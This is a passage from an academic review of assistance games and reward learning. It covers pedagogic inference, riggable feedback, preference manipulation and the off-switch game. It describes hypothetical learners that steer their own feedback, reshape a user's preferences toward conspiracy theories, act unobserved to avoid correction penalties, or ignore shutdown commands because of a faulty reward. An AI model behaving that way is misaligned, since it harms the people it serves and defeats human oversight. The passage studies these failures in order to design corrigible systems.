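where $\phi(\tau)$ are the feature counts of the trajectory, $\phi_\theta$ are the counts the robot would expect on average from someone with reward $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher gives up in order to be understood. In the paper's illustration, the expert visits only the best area, and the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The teacher also visits a second area of high reward, so the robot's estimate is much closer to the truth.

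Across 500 random rewards, the robot's later behaviour had a smaller shortfall after teaching than after expert demonstrations, for both numbers of features. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while one that expects near-perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the human cannot show it which one is right.

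These teachers were simulated and knew how the robot would interpret them. Another reviewer asked whether the advantage came from showing only one trajectory. That seems plausible, since several expert demonstrations from different starting points would also cover more of the grid.

### When the learner is wrong about teaching

A learner that expects the human to teach can draw stronger conclusions, but those conclusions may be false. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person walking to a goal, where the robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal human, who just wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human would walk on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching would therefore take a person's use of the pavement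 to mean that the grass is not allowed, which may be false if the person is literal.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal human, lowers that probability to one third, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic human, lowers it to zero. The pedagogic robot's conclusion is unjustified if the person wasn't trying to teach anything.

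Write $U_{hr}$ for the payoff that the human and the robot share. The first subscript is 1 for a pedagogic human and 0 for a literal one, and the second does the same for the robot. Milli and Dragan prove that

$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best reply to a pedagogic human. The second holds by assumption, since a pedagogic human is assumed to do at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best reply to a literal human. A robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching therefore gets a payoff no higher than one that wrongly assumes the human is not.

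The designer chooses only the robot, so this ranking doesn't settle which one to build. The better choice depends on how many people teach and on how much harm each kind of error does with the same person. The ranking doesn't compare those harms.

Data from real people favour the literal robot. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people on small grids with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others were told that someone else would learn from their demonstration, and they also earned that learner's points. The pedagogic robot inferred the reward less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot, but not significantly.

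Differences between people are part of the explanation. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of those who were asked to teach. But simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, which would still have put it ahead of the literal robot. People must therefore depart from the model in other ways too, and these departures seem to affect the literal robot less.

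A more accurate model of human behaviour doesn't necessarily help either. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible rewards and three possible behaviours. The first behaviour always indicates reward 1 and the third always indicates reward 2, so only the second is ambiguous. One model predicts the data four times as well as another because it is right about how often the third behaviour occurs, but that frequency doesn't help the robot infer the reward. The other model is more accurate about the ambiguous behaviour, so it is better for inference.

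### A goal that literal inference cannot reach

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a robot should expect the human to teach it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the human wants. At one point, the next block must go at the side to build shape A, but the side and the top are equally good for shape B.

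Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 25%, and the human puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants A always does this, while someone who wants B does it half the time. Its probability for A becomes

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

so it goes on to build B. If the human puts the block on top, the robot also builds B. Someone who wants A therefore has no way to get it. This happens whenever the initial probability of A is below one third, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

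A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted B would have used the top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. If A is the true goal 25% of the time, the chance of building the right shape is as follows:

| | Human teaches | Human doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

These figures are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking. But the robot that expects teaching is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. It also lets anyone who understands how it interprets the blocks get either shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this responsiveness valuable even when the robot's model of the human is wrong. They prove that a single round of such reasoning finds the best joint strategy if the players can match each goal to a different action.

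Literal inference is the safer default for people who have had no instructions, because the human data support it. A designer should still check whether it makes some goals unreachable. If it does, telling users how the robot interprets their actions may be better than hoping they will work it out.

### When the learner can choose its feedback

A learner that acts can also affect what it learns. In the cooperative game, both players see every state, so the learner cannot hide anything from the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a broader model in which each player's actions can change what the other observes. It then matters whether the learner treats feedback as evidence about the reward or as the definition of the reward.

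Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ after every possible history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the true reward depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the learner is merely finding out which environment it is in:

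$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Otherwise the process is influenceable. A weaker requirement is that it be unriggable, meaning that the average reward function the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever policy the learner follows.

In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and settles the question by asking one parent. The banker's reward is easier to earn, so it yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. The child has two actions, asking the mother and asking the father, and chooses the one with the higher expected reward under whatever answer it will get:

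| What the child believes beforehand | Ask mother | Ask father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child asks the mother because her answer is easier to satisfy. It learns nothing, since it already knew what both parents would say. Suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 under either career. The child still asks her, for a total of 9. Asking the father would have been better by 1 whether the child became a banker or a doctor, so the child accepts a loss under every reward it is supposed to be learning about.

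The middle row is influenceable because the parents may disagree, so the environment alone doesn't determine the reward. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking the mother makes banking the right career and asking the father makes it medicine. The learner's influence over the reward can do harm even though the average reward is the same for both actions. In a simulation on a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct. The learner asked the father because he was closer, and earned 5.2 on average by its own measure. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned 2.45, while a learner that always asked her earned 5.0.

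When both parents were certain to say doctor, the learner avoided asking either. Without an answer, it assigned each career a probability of one half, so collecting the banker's money had an expected reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, which the learner could predict it would be told to adopt if it asked, the same behaviour earned −0.1.

The same incentive can arise with corrections. RLIF, for instance, treats each takeover as a penalty, so a robot trained with it would gain by acting out of the supervisor's sight if it could. A robot that treats takeovers as evidence about a reward the person already has would not gain in this way, because acting unobserved provides no evidence about that reward.

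Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The learner's goal becomes the reward it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The learner can then act differently without changing its goal. However, the designer must specify the default policy and what counts as asking before the learner starts. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this remedy conflicts with the wish to correct the process later.

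### Whether a fixed reward removes the incentive

The dispute began with a blog post. In it, Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative or not, has no adequate model of a human. A learner that can predict and manipulate people would therefore make them confirm whichever reward is easiest to maximise. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, two other researchers on AI alignment, replied in the comments that this misdescribes the method. If the human's $\theta$ is fixed before the learner acts, and the learner uses one consistent probability model, then for every action $a$

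$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, P(\theta \mid o, a) = P(\theta)$$

where $o$ is what the learner observes afterwards. No action can shift its expected belief towards an easy reward. In the terms of the 2020 paper, the process is uninfluenceable.

Taylor illustrated this with a learner that can give someone heroin. The learner assigns a 40% probability to the person liking the drug, which would make giving it worth 5, and a 60% probability to the person disliking it, which would make giving it worth −5. In its model, people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving the drug is worth −1 on average and yields no extra information, so the learner doesn't give it.

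The manipulation appears if the learner also has a second model, which correctly predicts that anyone who gets heroin will ask for more. The learner then expects a request, and under its first model that request would raise the probability that the person likes heroin to 73% and the value of giving it to about 2.3. Taylor objected that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed a learner that plans with one model and interprets answers with another.

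Armstrong responded that a single bad model is enough. Suppose the learner assumes that people are always rational and that their preferences may depend on circumstances. It predicts that a person forced to take heroin will ask for more, and concludes that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. Its predictions are correct and its beliefs are consistent, but it still gives people the drug. Christiano agreed that models linking behaviour to preferences are very hard to specify, and considered this a more direct criticism of the whole approach.

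The reply is right that a learner of this kind has no incentive to steer its own beliefs, but the rejoinder is also right that the learner can still be unsafe if its model is wrong. Better predictions cannot always expose the error because, as noted earlier, behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's reward from their planning.

### Preferences that the learner can change

Christiano and Taylor's reply also requires a reward that stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, partly because of what the learner does. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates being shown them at −100 at first, and at 100 once they have influenced him. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories loses 100 on the first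 step and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps the system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this result, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would hold him to those preferences even if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. One requires every version of the person to prefer the system's behaviour to inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction. Making his preferences part of the state would help the system predict them, but it wouldn't determine which version of Bob should judge the outcome.

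Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before the interaction begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The learner in an assistance game (another name for the cooperative game) assumes that the human has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. If some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true $\theta$ to find. This matters little for a laptop penalty, since most people can say roughly how long a detour they would accept, but it becomes serious when the learner has to weigh values that people cannot compare.

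### When uncertainty makes correction welcome

The correction protocols in earlier sections assume that the learner accepts the human's corrections. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a learner would have a reason to do so. Their robot can carry out an action immediately, propose it and wait for the human's reply, or switch itself off. If the human permits the action exactly when it benefits them, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

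Suppose the robot is about to take E, and a person who objects can move it to L. E is better than L by $3 - w$. The robot thinks $w$ is probably 2, which makes E better by 1, but may be 10, which makes E worse by 7. The table gives the value of each choice relative to L. The last column shows how often the person could give the wrong reply before the robot would do better by ignoring them:

| Probability that $w = 2$ | Take E immediately | Wait for a person who never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
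|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 6.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A robot that is sure of the reward gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error is then a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

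$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{override})$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is its slope, and an override is any reply that differs from what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's reply depends strongly on $U$. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides happened at random. For a car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is small, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler's reply depends little on whether the car is driving well.

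Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this, because in the paper's calculations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less helpful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When that reason disappears

A robot's incentive to accept corrections weakens as it learns, because each informative correction reduces the uncertainty that made it willing to accept them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives an order at each step and can either follow it or do what its own estimate of the reward recommends. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. They also prove that the ideal robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human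 makes errors, a robot with a correct model increases the human's reward by occasionally disobeying.

If the robot's model lacked features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

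Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during an initial period and checks how often an estimate based on just the first order would have led it to follow that order. With a suitable estimation method and no missing features, the estimate should nearly always lead it to do so. If the estimate often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and eventually did as well as the original method when none were.

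The incentive can also disappear if the robot has another way to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that deference depends on the available information sources as well as on how well the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative learner follows shutdown requests under four conditions: it knows from its observations what the human values, it can control whether it shuts down, the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and it knows everything the human observed. The last condition is hard to meet, since people often intervene because they noticed something the learner missed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this situation by giving the human and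 the learner different observations.

A wrong reward model is more dangerous than any of these, because the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. That exceeds 1 for both values of $\theta$, so neither an order nor a shutdown command from the human changes its choice. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50. This reduces the expected total by 2.5, which is more than the human's maximum gain, so the robot isn't worth using.

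If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected total of 0.9. This still fails if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends that shutdown depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole reward model being correct.

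Two papers also separate shutdown from the inferred reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specified utilities guarantees that the assistant accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the state. Such a guarantee doesn't require the learner to remain uncertain about the laptop, so a robot that has settled on $w = 2$ would still stop when told to.
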